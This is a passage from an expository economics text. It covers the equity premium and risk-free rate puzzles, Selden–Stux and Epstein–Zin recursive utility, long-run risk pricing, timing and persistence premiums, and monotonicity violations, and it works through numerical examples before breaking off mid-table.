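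To test whether the single curvature is the source of the problem, Weil put recursive preferences, which have separate parameters for risk aversion and substitution, into Mehra and Prescott's economy. With β = 0.95 and γ = 20, the additive version gives a premium of 6.25 per cent but an interest rate of 18.65 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 and γ raised to 45, the recursive version gives a premium of 5.72 per cent and an interest rate of 0.85 per cent, close to the historical averages.

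So the restriction prevents the model from matching both returns, but without it the model still needs enormous risk aversion. Weil found that with more moderate risk aversion, separation makes the fit worse. If γ is 1 and the elasticity is 0.1, in line with Hall's estimate, the premium is 0.45 per cent and the interest rate is about 25 per cent. He called this the risk-free rate puzzle. People who strongly prefer level consumption should want to borrow against a growing income, which would push interest rates up, yet rates have been low.

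### Replies that keep expected utility

Mehra and Prescott's test combines additive expected utility with several other assumptions, so the two puzzles do not by themselves refute it, although critics often treat them as a refutation. Their model economy has complete markets, in which people can insure against any risk, and its consumption process contains no risks more severe than those in the sample. The survey *The Equity Premium: It's Still a Puzzle* (1995) concluded that economists had several plausible explanations for the low interest rate but none for the size of the premium. Some of these explanations do not change the preferences.

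Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that people demand a premium on stocks because they fear a rare disaster that has not occurred in the data. A small chance of such a disaster has a large effect in the additive model. If γ is 5 and each year brings an extra 1 per cent chance that consumption falls by 40 per cent, the premium in the lognormal formula rises from 0.6 to about 5 per cent, and the interest rate falls from 7.4 to −3.8 per cent before time preference is added. With ρ at 4.6 per cent, the interest rate is 0.8 per cent, as in the data.

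Weil thought Rietz's extreme scenarios somewhat absurd, and noted that milder ones don't solve the puzzle. In the example, a 15 per cent fall with the same probability adds only 0.2 points to the premium. The severity of the disaster matters far more than its likelihood, and a single country's history is weak evidence about either. An economy with a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster has a 40 per cent chance of going ninety years without one.

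Mehra and Prescott themselves expected the solution to come from incomplete markets. People cannot fully insure against losing a job or a business, so each household's consumption varies more than the national average. If γ is 3, the interest rate before time preference is 4.8 per cent in the representative-household economy. Adding an uninsured risk with a standard deviation of 10 per cent to each household's consumption growth lowers that rate to 0.3 per cent.

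The premium is harder to explain with household risk. If that risk is unrelated to the economy, it raises marginal utility by the same proportion in good and bad years and leaves the premium on a claim to total consumption unchanged. To explain the premium, household risk has to increase in recessions, when stocks do badly. Weil expected such risk to be central to explaining both puzzles, but Cochrane reported almost twenty years later that it had not become the consensus answer. One reason is that some groups of stocks have earned much higher returns than others relative to their risk, so a theory that explains only the gap between stocks and bonds is not enough.

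If people get used to a standard of living, utility may depend on the difference between consumption and a habit level. Suppose u is the power function with γ = 2, applied to this difference, and the habit is 90 per cent of consumption. A sudden 1 per cent fall in consumption reduces the difference by 10 per cent, so the person's relative risk aversion is 20. But if consumption and the habit both grow at 1.8 per cent a year, so does the difference, and marginal utility falls only as fast as it would with γ = 2 and no habit.

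Habits therefore allow a strong dislike of sudden losses without a correspondingly strong wish to borrow against growth. They keep expected utility but give up additivity. Weil cites work by George Constantinides in which a model with habits matches average returns much better than the standard model, though not the variability of returns. Cochrane counts habits among the preferences that can fit both the premium and the interest rate. He adds that they do so with high risk aversion, and that no model had yet explained the premium without it.

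**Measurement and luck.** Even fifty years of data leave the average stock return uncertain, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points if the standard deviation is 20 per cent a year. Cochrane suggests that American investors may have been lucky, and reports that many economists now put the expected premium at 2 or 3 per cent or less. With a premium of 3 per cent, his minimum γ would fall from 33 to about 12 if returns and consumption were perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.41, it would be about 30.

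McGrattan and Prescott (2003), in *Average Debt and Equity Returns*, revisited the puzzle, allowing for taxes, regulation and the cost of holding a diversified portfolio. They also replaced short-term debt with long-term debt, reasoning that people save over long periods. With these changes, the average real return in peacetime was almost 4 per cent on debt and slightly under 5 per cent on stocks. The additive model can produce the return on debt with γ = 1 and a rate of time preference a little above 2 per cent. If stocks were simply a claim to consumption, a premium of nearly 1 per cent would still require a γ of almost 8, which implies an interest rate of about 10 per cent before time preference.

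## Recursive utility: how dependence between periods comes to count

In the late 1970s, economists began to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time by giving each its own function. The simplest model with two functions still ignores dependence between dates, and it implies that people will abandon their own plans. Removing this inconsistency while keeping both functions makes dependence count.

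### Selden's two steps

Selden (1978), in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs*, considered a person who knows her consumption at the first date and faces a gamble at the second. He assumed that she follows expected utility when she compares gambles that come with the same first-date consumption, but did not assume this when first-date consumption differs.

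This is enough for a valuation in two steps. She first replaces the second-date gamble with its certainty equivalent, which she calculates with a function v. That leaves two sure amounts, and she ranks such pairs by her preferences over sure paths. If those preferences are additive, a plan is worth

u(c_0) + βu(ĉ_1), where ĉ_1 = v⁻¹(E[v(c_1)]).

In Selden's savings example, u and v are both power functions, each with its own parameter. Expected utility would force the two parameters to be equal. Selden also proved that if the consumer's attitude to second-date risk does not depend on first-date consumption, every two-date expected utility model is a special case of his, but some of his models are not expected utility models.

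To see what he gave up, suppose u is the square root, v is the logarithm and there is no discounting. A coin toss decides consumption at the second date.

| Plan | First date | Second date, heads | Second date, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| B | 64 | 144 | 49 |

Both plans give a path worth 20 if the coin falls heads and 15 if it falls tails, so expected utility requires her to be indifferent between them. But the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 50 in plan A and 84 in plan B, which makes plan A worth 17.07 and plan B worth 17.17. She prefers B because she judges the second-date gamble on its own, and a gamble between 144 and 49 is proportionally less risky than one between 100 and 25. Her preference violates the condition on rows in Mongin and Pivato's theorem.

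### Certainty equivalents at every date

Selden and Stux extended the formula to any number of dates:

U = Σ_t β^t u(ĉ_t), where ĉ_t = v⁻¹(E[v(c_t)]).

Each ĉ_t depends only on the marginal distribution at date t, so the plan's value depends only on the marginal distributions. With square-root u, logarithmic v and β = 0.9, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 or 25 is 50 at both dates, and the repeated, independent and offsetting plans are all worth 13.44. Kubler and colleagues note this indifference to correlation. When the risk resolves does not matter either, because the formula uses only the probabilities at the start. A model can therefore separate risk preferences from time preferences completely and still ignore dependence, as expected discounted utility does.

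A problem arises when the person applies the formula again at a later date, using what she then knows. Suppose that under the repeated plan, after tails, she could replace 25 at both dates with 49 at the first and 9 at the second.

| If tails brings | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 25 | 13.44 | 9.5 |
| 49, then 9 | 13.30 | 9.7 |

Before the toss she intends to refuse the swap, because consumption of 9 is one of two possible outcomes at the second date and lowers the certainty equivalent for that date from 50 to 30. After tails no risk remains and only u matters, so she accepts, even though nothing has happened that she did not foresee.

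Such a person may stick to her original plan, revise it at every date without expecting to, or foresee her revisions and plan around them. Epstein reports that the early applied studies assumed the second of these.

She could avoid the reversal by never changing her first ranking. After tails, she would still count the 100 she would have consumed after heads. Epstein does not consider this irrational, since people feel disappointment and relief about what might have been. But a model in which every unrealised possibility keeps affecting choice is very hard to use.

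### Consistency, timing and separation

Kubler and colleagues ask when a model can be consistent over time, let u and v be chosen independently, and allow for people who do not care when they learn the outcome of a consumption risk. For consumption plans in general, the standard models cannot do all three. Selden and Stux's formula is not consistent over time. Within the consistent class that Kreps and Porteus describe, indifference to when the outcome is learned brings back expected utility, and with it the tie between u and v.

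But the three can coexist when the available plans are limited. In the problem that Kubler and colleagues study, a person divides her wealth at each date between consumption and one-period assets, and both u and v are power functions. They prove that her choices under Selden and Stux's formula are consistent if and only if the best portfolio has the same certainty equivalent return in every state that can occur at a given date, though this return may differ between dates. Returns that are independent across dates satisfy the condition.

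With power functions, the share of wealth the investor consumes does not depend on how rich she is. If her prospects are also the same in every state, she will consume the same share and hold the same portfolio whatever has happened, so she has no reason to revise her plan.

Actual returns do not meet this condition exactly, so the paper measures the loss from the inconsistency, as a percentage of consumption, by comparing the plan a person would commit to at the start with the one she carries out when she foresees her own revisions. The calculation covers 60 years and uses returns from a two-state model that Angelo Melino and Alan Yang fitted to historical averages and variances. With relative risk aversion of 10, the loss is about 1 per cent or less for an elasticity of substitution up to 0.75. At an elasticity of 1.5, a common choice in finance, the paper's introduction gives a loss of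 about 4 per cent and its detailed results about 7. So the formula is a reasonable approximation for people who are fairly unwilling to shift consumption over time, but a doubtful one for the investors in many asset pricing models.

### Building recursive utility

Epstein reaches a consistent model by a different route. He requires that the ranking of plans from any date onwards depend neither on possibilities that did not come true nor on past consumption, and that the same utility function apply at every date. A function with these properties can be built backwards from the last date. Utility today then combines today's consumption with a certainty equivalent of tomorrow's utility. In the most common version,

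V_t = u(c_t) + β φ⁻¹(E_t[φ(V_(t+1))]),

where φ is an increasing function and utility at the last date is simply u(c).

One applies the formula backwards from the last date. At each earlier date, one applies φ to each possible value of next period's utility, averages the results, applies the inverse of φ, discounts, and adds u of current consumption. The function φ evaluates gambles over utility from the next date onwards, whereas v in Selden and Stux's formula evaluates consumption at one date at a time.

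Plans are consistent because V_t rises whenever V_(t+1) rises in any state that can occur. In the example of the swap after tails, with φ = ln, the person's value for the repeated plan before the toss is 13.44 if tails brings 25 at both dates and 13.58 if it brings 49 and then 9. She prefers the swap both before the toss and after tails comes up.

This structure rests on the axioms that Kreps and Porteus gave in 1978. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a class of recursive preferences over consumption lotteries, which need not conform to expected utility. The special case that now carries their names uses power functions throughout. Write ψ for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, γ for relative risk aversion, ρ = 1 − 1/ψ and α = 1 − γ. Then

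u(c) = c^ρ/ρ and φ(x) = (1/α)(ρx)^(α/ρ).

Together these give φ(u(c)) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the power function with parameter γ. Preferences over sure paths depend only on β and ψ, because φ and φ⁻¹ cancel when there is no risk to average over. The parameter γ measures aversion to a gamble that resolves at once and scales consumption at all remaining dates by the same factor.

If γ = 1/ψ, then α = ρ and φ(x) = x, so the formula becomes V_t = u(c_t) + βE_t[V_(t+1)], which is expected discounted utility. Within this family, the additive model holds only when γ = 1/ψ.

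Epstein and Zin's model and Selden and Stux's can also give the same results away from that line. Suppose consumption is 100 today and doubles or halves on a separate coin toss at each of the next two dates. With ψ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.9, both formulas give 27.1. Kubler and colleagues prove that under their condition on returns, the two models lead to the same saving and the same portfolios. The models still treat early news differently, but under that condition no plan available to the person involves early news about later consumption.

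### The running example

Let u be the square root, β = 0.9 and φ = ln. This is the Epstein–Zin case with relative risk aversion of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 2. (The formula above has 2√c in place of √c, which changes no ranking.)

Under the independent plan, second-date utility is 10 or 5. If she sees the second toss only at the second date, the certainty equivalent of that utility is √(10 × 5) = 7.07. Discounted, this adds 6.36 to first-date utility, so V_0 is 16.36 if the first toss is heads and 11.36 if it is tails. Before the first toss, the plan is worth √(16.36 × 11.36) = 13.64. If she instead sees both tosses at the first date, V_0 is 19, 14.5, 14 or 9.5, and the plan is worth 13.84.

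| Plan | When she sees the outcome | Value | Equivalent constant consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | One toss at the first date | 13.44 | 50.0 |
| Independent | Second toss at the second date | 13.64 | 51.5 |
| Independent | Both tosses at the first date | 13.84 | 53.0 |
| Offsetting | One toss at the first date | 14.25 | 56.2 |

Expected discounted utility puts all four at 14.25.

The rows where she learns everything at the first date show the effect of dependence alone. The value falls from 14.25 to 13.84 to 13.44 as dependence rises. Kihlstrom and Mirman's device gives the same values with a logarithm, because when all risk resolves at once the recursion applies φ only once, to lifetime utility. Dependence counts because it changes the spread of V_0, since a good outcome at the first date brings good prospects in the repeated plan and poor ones in the offsetting plan.

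The two rows for the independent plan differ only in timing. Learning the second toss a date sooner is worth 0.20, though she can do nothing with the knowledge. If she waits, she faces a gamble at the second date between 10 and 5, where one outcome is twice the other. If she learns early after a good first date, the same toss decides between 19 and 14.5. The proportional difference is smaller because both outcomes include the utility of the first date, and someone with a logarithmic φ minds proportional differences.

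For any φ, the rule is easiest to state with Kreps and Porteus's version of the recursion. Writing Ũ for φ(V), it becomes

Ũ_t = φ(u(c_t) + βφ⁻¹(E_t[Ũ_(t+1)])).

Early news puts each possible value inside the bracket in place of the average, and the average is then taken over the results. The consumer gains from this if the right-hand side is convex in E_t[Ũ_(t+1)] and loses if it is concave. Epstein notes that in the Epstein–Zin case she prefers early resolution if α < ρ, which means γ > 1/ψ, and late resolution if γ < 1/ψ.

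Her attitude to dependence reverses at the same point. With γ = 0 and ψ = 2, φ(x) is proportional to x², and the four rows of the table are worth 15.02, 14.83, 14.64 and 14.25. She likes dependence and would rather learn the outcome later.

The effects accumulate over longer horizons. Suppose consumption each day is either 100 or 25, forever, with equal chances on the first day, and β = 0.95. If a new coin toss decides consumption each day, the prospect is worth the same as a constant 56.25 a day in the additive model and 55.9 in the recursive model with φ = ln. If consumption instead stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, the additive value does not change, but the recursive value falls to 54.1.

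### Hedging against information

Someone who likes early news loses hedging when consumption in different periods is dependent, but gains information. Stanca works out when the loss is larger than the gain.

He starts from an independent plan with the same distribution at both dates and applies Epstein and Tanny's correlation-increasing changes one at a time. Each change makes consumption more likely to stay the same from the first date to the second. He proves that each change also makes first-date consumption more informative about second-date consumption, in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another in this sense if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. First-date consumption gives no information about second-date consumption in the independent plan and complete information in the repeated plan.

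In Stanca's terminology, a person is correlation averse if she ranks the independent plan above any plan reached in this way and, among those, a less dependent plan above a more dependent one. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- utility can take any positive value, however large;
- φ has three continuous derivatives;
- φ produces a preference for early resolution whatever u and β are.

Under these assumptions, every decision maker with this φ is correlation averse if and only if φ is concave and its relative risk aversion, −xφ''(x)/φ'(x), never falls as x rises. The main proof covers two risky dates, and a supplement extends it to an infinite horizon.

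Let X be the uncertain utility of one date and μ(X) = φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]) its certainty equivalent. The repeated plan is worth μ((1+β)X), because one toss determines utility at both dates. The independent plan is worth μ(X + βμ(X)), because utility at the second date is still uncertain after the first toss and is therefore valued at its certainty equivalent.

The preference for early resolution implies that absolute risk aversion, −φ''/φ', does not rise with utility. A larger sure amount therefore does not make a person with this preference more averse to a given gamble, so the independent plan is worth at least (1+β)μ(X). Non-decreasing relative risk aversion means that scaling up a gamble by some factor raises its certainty equivalent by no more than that factor, so the repeated plan is worth at most (1+β)μ(X). She therefore prefers the independent plan. With φ = ln, the certainty equivalent rises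 by exactly that factor, and the repeated plan is worth 1.9 × 7.07 = 13.44.

If relative risk aversion falls as utility rises, the benefit of early information can outweigh the dislike of repeated outcomes. Let φ(x) = ln(x − 4), which is defined for the utilities in the running example because they are all above 4. Relative risk aversion is then 5 at a utility of 5 and about 1.3 at a utility of 19. The repeated plan is worth 13.08 and the independent plan with gradual news 12.96. This person still prefers the offsetting plan, at 14.25. She would also prefer the independent plan to the repeated one if she could see both tosses at once, so she accepts the repeated plan's dependence only because the first toss tells her about the second.

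Stanca shows separately that when two plans give the same news, as the repeated and offsetting plans do, a preference for the offsetting plan requires only that φ be concave. His stricter condition matters for comparisons such as a single toss for life against a new toss every day. Epstein–Zin utility meets it when ψ > 1 and γ ≥ 1/ψ, since its φ has constant relative risk aversion. The exponential φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use, has rising relative risk aversion. But it only just satisfies the theorem's assumption about timing, because the person is indifferent to early news when β = 1.

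Under a slightly stronger condition on φ, the recursion can also describe a person who fears that the stated probabilities are wrong. If φ is exponential, she behaves as if an opponent chose the probabilities to hurt her but faced a penalty for moving them away from the stated ones. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With θ = 10, she values the repeated plan as if tails had a probability of 0.72, and the plan is worth 13.16 after the penalty is added back. For the offsetting plan, the worst-case probability is 0.51, because being wrong about the coin would hurt her little. Positive dependence hurts her because an error about one toss would then affect every date.

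### How news about growth gets a price

Under recursive utility, an asset exposed to news about later consumption can earn a premium even if current consumption does not move with the news. In the earlier example, everyone consumes 100 today and 100 at date 1, and a coin tossed at date 1 decides whether everyone consumes 100 or 25 at date 2. With φ = ln, lifetime utility from date 1 is 19 after heads and 14.5 after tails. An extra dollar at date 1 adds the same period utility in both cases, but a logarithmic φ weights that utility in inverse proportion to lifetime utility, so the dollar is worth more after tails.

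| | Additive | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Price today of a dollar at date 1 if heads | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Price today of a dollar at date 1 if tails | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Sure return from today to date 1 | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Expected return to date 1 on a claim to all date-2 consumption | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Expected return to date 1 on a bond that pays a dollar at date 2 | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The claim to consumption is worth 90 at date 1 after heads and 45 after tails. Because it loses value on bad news, its holders now earn a premium of 5.2 percentage points. People accept a lower return on the bond, which gains value on bad news.

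Bansal and Yaron (2004), in *Risks for the Long Run*, built a model of the stock market on this effect. In the simpler of its versions, monthly consumption growth follows

ln(c_(t+1)/c_t) = m + x_t + σε_(t+1),
x_(t+1) = a x_t + σ_x η_(t+1),

where m is average growth, x is a small predictable component, and ε and η are independent standard normal shocks. The usual parameters, which Stanca lists, are σ = 0.0078, σ_x = 0.00034, a = 0.979 and β = 0.998. The predictable component accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance of monthly growth, but half of any shock to it remains after almost three years.

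The mechanism is easiest to follow when the elasticity of substitution is 1. Epstein–Zin utility, measured in units of consumption, is then

ln U_t = (1−β) ln c_t + (β/(1−γ)) ln E_t[U_(t+1)^(1−γ)].

One can solve this by trying ln U_t = ln c_t + Bx_t + D, where B and D are constants. Matching the terms in x_t gives B = β(1 + aB), so

B = β/(1 − βa) = 43.5.

A typical piece of growth news, one standard deviation of σ_xη, changes expected monthly growth by 0.034 percentage points and lifetime utility by 1.5 per cent. A typical shock to consumption itself is 23 times as large but changes lifetime utility by only 0.8 per cent.

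The price today of a dollar next month, per unit of probability, is

β (c_t/c_(t+1)) × U_(t+1)^(1−γ) / E_t[U_(t+1)^(1−γ)].

If γ = 1, the last factor disappears and only consumption matters. If γ is above 1, a dollar is worth more in states where lifetime utility is low, including those where only the outlook has worsened. With γ = 10, an asset that loses 1 per cent of its value on a typical piece of bad growth news earns an extra 1.6 per cent a year. An asset that loses 1 per cent on a typical fall in current consumption earns an extra 0.9 per cent a year, as it would in the additive model with γ = 10. For other elasticities, the premium for growth news is roughly proportional to γ − 1/ψ, which is zero in the additive case.

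The second ingredient in Bansal and Yaron's model is uncertainty about growth that varies over time. News of greater uncertainty lowers lifetime utility, so investors require a premium to hold assets whose prices fall on such news. With both ingredients, the model can account for the size of the equity premium, the low interest rate and the volatility of the stock market.

Weil's earlier experiment with recursive utility failed to explain the premium at moderate risk aversion largely because it kept Mehra and Prescott's growth process, in which growth tends to be slightly lower after a good year. News in that economy therefore has little effect on forecasts of the distant future. The low interest rate, by contrast, comes from separating ψ from γ. With ψ = 1.5, consumption growth of 1.8 per cent a year adds only 1.2 percentage points to the interest rate, compared with 18 in the additive model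 with γ = 10.

Stocks earn the premium because their prices fall on bad news about growth, which makes them a poor hedge, and not because investors like early news. Stanca concludes that the persistent component raises the premium despite investors' preference for information.

As in most models, persistence here also widens the marginal distributions at distant dates, and Selden and Stux's formula isolates that effect because it leaves out dependence between periods. With ψ = 1 and the same γ and β, it gives a loss from the growth shocks about 5 per cent larger than the recursive formula does. The wider marginal distributions are therefore enough to explain why persistent growth shocks are so unwelcome. Recursive utility adds a price on the news itself when it arrives.

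The weak point is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. With ψ = 1, a claim to all future consumption is worth a fixed multiple of current consumption, so growth news does not move its price and the claim earns no premium for growth risk. With ψ below 1, bad growth news raises its price. Bansal and Yaron therefore need ψ above 1, and the usual choice is 1.5. But the pooled estimates average 0.5, and Kubler and colleagues cite a recent study of consumers' expectations that puts ψ between 0.5 and 0.8. At these values, stocks could still fall on bad growth news if dividends respond to it much more strongly than consumption does.

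## What recursive utility costs

The usual form of recursive utility has one parameter for risk aversion, γ, and one for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. A modeller who chooses both to fit stock returns cannot separately adjust how much a person values early news or how strongly she dislikes persistent risk. Critics have worked out what the usual values, a γ of 7.5 or 10 and a ψ of 1.5, imply about these attitudes.

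### The timing premium

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, imagine a person whose consumption follows the long-run risk model, in which growth has a small but persistent component. She learns her consumption month by month, but she could learn all her future consumption next month by giving up a fixed fraction of it at every date. She could not use the information to change her consumption. The timing premium is the largest fraction she would give up.

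The premium has an exact formula when ψ is 1 and the volatility of growth is constant. Let s be the standard deviation of the change in log lifetime utility that one month's news brings. With the usual parameters, s is about 1.7 per cent. The timing premium is then

π = 1 − exp[−½(γ−1) s² β²/(1−β²)].

With β = 0.998, this gives 20 per cent for γ = 7.5 and 27 per cent for γ = 10.

The premium is large because learning early halves the penalty for risk. The recursion subtracts ½(γ−1)s² from log utility for each month's news and weights the subtraction for month t by β^t. These weights add up to 499. If she learns everything next month, the news about month t moves her lifetime utility by only β^(t−1) times as much, because its effect is discounted from month t back to next month. The penalty depends on the square of that movement, so the weights become β^(2t−1), which add up to 250.

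For other values of ψ, Epstein and colleagues computed the premium numerically, and they repeated the exercise for other consumption processes.

| Consumption process | γ | ψ | Timing premium (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 23 |
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29 |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31 |
| Independent growth from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
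| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Rare disasters with a persistent, changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42 |

Persistence raises the premium because each piece of news affects many later months. Without the persistent changes in probability, the premium in the last row would be 22 per cent.

Epstein and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter of her consumption for knowledge she cannot use. They concede that introspection is subjective, but economists already rely on it when they reject values of γ above 10. Without similar scrutiny, the taste for early news would be a free parameter for modellers.

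The anxiety of waiting can't justify the premium within recursive utility. If anxiety grew with the length of the wait, a person's willingness to bear a given risk would change as the date approached, and she would abandon her plans. Recursive utility rules this out by construction. The premium could instead reflect the value of early news for plans that the model leaves out, an argument that goes back to Kreps and Porteus, but someone would have to describe plans valuable enough to justify a premium of this size.

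Epstein regards the taste for early news as a drawback of separating γ from ψ, and whether it is acceptable depends on how strong the taste is. A modeller can keep the taste weak by setting ψ close to 1/γ. But when γ is well above 1, this puts ψ below 1, which in the long-run risk model makes the riskless interest rate too high or too volatile.

### Measuring the premium

Early news about money helps people plan, so Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, used time instead of money as the reward. Sixty-one participants came to the laboratory for an introductory session and were due to return one week later and again four weeks after that. Each later session lasted 90 minutes, which the subjects divided between watching YouTube and a deliberately dull task of moving sliders on a screen.

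A coin toss decided whether subjects spent the last session watching videos for 85 minutes and working for 5, or the reverse. Subjects chose between a toss at the end of the first session and a toss at the start of the last one. By varying the sure amount of work in the middle session, Meissner and Pfeiffer measured how much viewing time each subject would give up for the early toss.

The average premium for learning the result five weeks sooner was 4.52 per cent of total viewing time. Most subjects were indifferent, a minority strongly preferred the early toss, and nobody strongly preferred the late one. Stanca, citing the version published in 2022, reports that 40 per cent of subjects had a premium of exactly zero.

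The 4.52 per cent premium is not directly comparable with the 31 per cent of the long-run risk model, because the first concerns an afternoon's entertainment and the second a lifetime. The recursion can instead be applied to the same coin toss. With ψ = 1.5 and no discounting, a person with γ = 2 would give up 21 per cent of her viewing time to have the coin tossed early, but a person with γ = 10 only 4 per cent. Someone that cautious values both options at little more than their worst outcome, which early news does not change. The average premium of 4.52 per cent is therefore compatible with γ = 10, but such premiums are a poor guide to γ in general.

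The results for individuals are stronger evidence against the model. Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each subject's attitudes to risk, delay and uneven consumption, and used Epstein and Zin's formula to predict the subject's timing premium. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the measured premiums. Errors in estimating several parameters from a few choices would weaken any such correlation, but the experiment still does not support the model's link between timing and the other attitudes. Kubler and colleagues cite this experiment and the thought experiment as reasons to look for models that allow people to be indifferent to timing.

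### The persistence premium

Stanca asks what fraction of her consumption the same person would give up to remove all persistence from the growth component. He calls this the persistence premium. With ψ = 1 it is

π = 1 − exp[−½(γ−1) σ_x² (B² − β²) β/(1−β)],

where σ_x is the standard deviation of shocks to the growth component and B = 43.5 is the effect of that component on log lifetime utility. Without persistence, B would equal β. The premium is 30 per cent for γ = 7.5 and about 40 per cent for γ = 10. Stanca thinks this unreasonably high, because the persistent component accounts for so little of the variation in growth.

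However, most of the premium comes from a dislike of the wider spread of consumption that persistence creates at distant dates, rather than from a dislike of dependence. Selden and Stux's formula, which counts only that spread, gives a premium of 31 per cent for γ = 7.5 and 41 per cent for γ = 10. Stanca finds that his result barely changes when monthly growth is equally variable with and without persistence, but this doesn't equalise the uncertainty about the level of consumption decades ahead. The premium is mainly evidence that γ = 10 implies a very strong dislike of uncertain long-run growth.

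Stanca then looks for a more reasonable γ using Rohde and Yu's experiment, in which students valued two uncertain payments of 5 or 10 euros. He takes one of their averages, in which subjects valued independent payments 0.8 per cent more than repeated ones. Epstein–Zin utility reproduces this gap with γ of about 1.2 if ψ is 1.5, or about 1 if ψ is 1. With γ = 1.03 and ψ = 1, the persistence premium in the long-run risk model falls to 0.2 per cent. But with γ so close to 1/ψ, the extra return on assets exposed to growth news would almost disappear too.

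Stanca uses the comparison in which the subjects showed the least correlation aversion. With ψ = 1.5, matching the gap between offsetting and independent payments requires a γ between 2 and 3.

| Gap in value (% of the independent plan) | Observed | γ = 1.2 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent minus repeated | −2.1 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Offsetting minus independent | 6.3 to 9.1 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 29 |

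No single γ fits both rows, and γ = 10 fits neither. These calculations assume the student consumes only her winnings. If she pooled them with 1,000 euros of other spending, even γ = 10 would imply gaps of only about 0.4 per cent. The data therefore rule out γ = 10 only for people who consider their winnings separately, as the subjects apparently did.

### Loosening the tie

Stanca's proposed remedy is a more flexible φ, the function that evaluates gambles over future utility:

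φ(x) = ((1−g)/g) × (x/(1−g) + b)^g,

where g is below 1 and not zero, and b is at least zero. Epstein–Zin utility with ψ above 1 is the case b = 0. The relative risk aversion of φ is 1/(1/(1−g) + b/x), so it rises with utility x whenever b is positive, and the person is correlation averse. With two parameters in φ, a modeller can combine strong risk aversion with either a strong or a weak taste for early news.

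At one extreme, g falls without limit and φ becomes the exponential function −exp(−x/b). If ψ = 1.5 and b = 3.2, a person with this φ values independent payments in Rohde and Yu's experiment 3.4 per cent more than repeated ones, the same gap as in the Epstein–Zin case with γ = 10. Her φ has a relative risk aversion of about 3.6 in that gamble, compared with 28 in the Epstein–Zin case. Without discounting, she is also indifferent to when she learns the outcome.

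So a strong dislike of dependence requires neither extreme risk aversion nor a strong taste for early news. But Stanca makes the comparison for small gambles and does not fit the new function to asset returns. The new function also lacks a convenient property of Epstein–Zin utility, which ranks two plans the same way if all consumption in both is doubled. Models of a growing economy often rely on this property to keep saving rates and risk premiums stable as people become richer.

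### Choosing a plan that is worse in every state

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) find in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* that several of Epstein and Zin's models violate monotonicity, the requirement that a plan be preferred if it gives the better consumption path in every state.

This example uses the two plans that illustrated Selden's formula, except that plan B's first-date consumption is 63 instead of 64. As before, u is the square root and there is no discounting. With φ = ln, this is the Epstein–Zin case with γ = 1 and ψ = 2. The coin lands at the second date.

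| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the first date | 100 | 63 |
| Second date, heads | 100 | 144 |
| Second date, tails | 25 | 49 |
| Lifetime utility, heads | 20 | 19.94 |
| Lifetime utility, tails | 15 | 14.94 |
| Value before the toss | 17.07 | 17.10 |

She chooses plan B even though plan A is better whichever way the coin falls. A preference for learning the result early can't explain this, because she learns it at the same time in both plans.

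This again happens because the recursion applies φ only to utility from the second date onwards, so she judges the second-date gamble on its own. Moving utility from the first date to the second makes the gamble look smaller to her, although the difference between her two possible lives is still 5.

Avoiding this requires that adding a fixed amount of utility to every outcome raise the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. The exponential function has this property, so with φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x) she prefers plan A. Expected utility over consumption paths also has it, since it averages the lifetime utilities themselves. According to *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014), the only monotone stationary preferences of Kreps and Porteus's type are the exponential form and the Uzawa form, which is expected utility with Epstein's variable discount factor.

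The slides *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings* conclude that only the exponential form both satisfies monotonicity and separates risk aversion from substitution. With this form, however, doubling all consumption can again change the ranking of plans. The exponential and Epstein–Zin forms coincide when ψ is 1, and in that case monotonicity holds and doubling all consumption leaves the ranking unchanged. But Bansal and Yaron need ψ above 1.

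A failure of monotonicity can change the answers to ordinary economic questions, such as whether more risk-averse people save more. A defender of Epstein–Zin utility can point out that the example depends on a difference of 0.06 in lifetime utility, and that such plans may rarely be on offer. According to the slides, the violations have little effect in their model of saving over a lifetime.

Suppose a person has 100 now and will receive either 100 or 25 at the second date, with equal probability. She can save at no interest, does not discount, and has Epstein–Zin utility with ψ = 2. She saves 36 if her risk aversion γ is 2, 41 if it is 6 and 38 if it is 50, so beyond some point greater risk aversion makes her save less. With an exponential φ, her saving rises steadily with risk aversion, from 25 in the additive case towards 37.5.

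*Comparative Risk Aversion* (Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand, 2010) finds that greater risk aversion can raise or lower precautionary saving under Epstein–Zin utility. *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* (Bommier and Le Grand, 2019) proves that it always raises precautionary saving under monotone recursive preferences, even when people face borrowing limits. The proof covers people who live forever and face deterministic interest rates, with any income process in which a higher income today makes higher incomes tomorrow more likely.

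### Stochastic impatience

The exponential form does not escape the next objection. Dillenberger and colleagues ask people to consider two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes.

| | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
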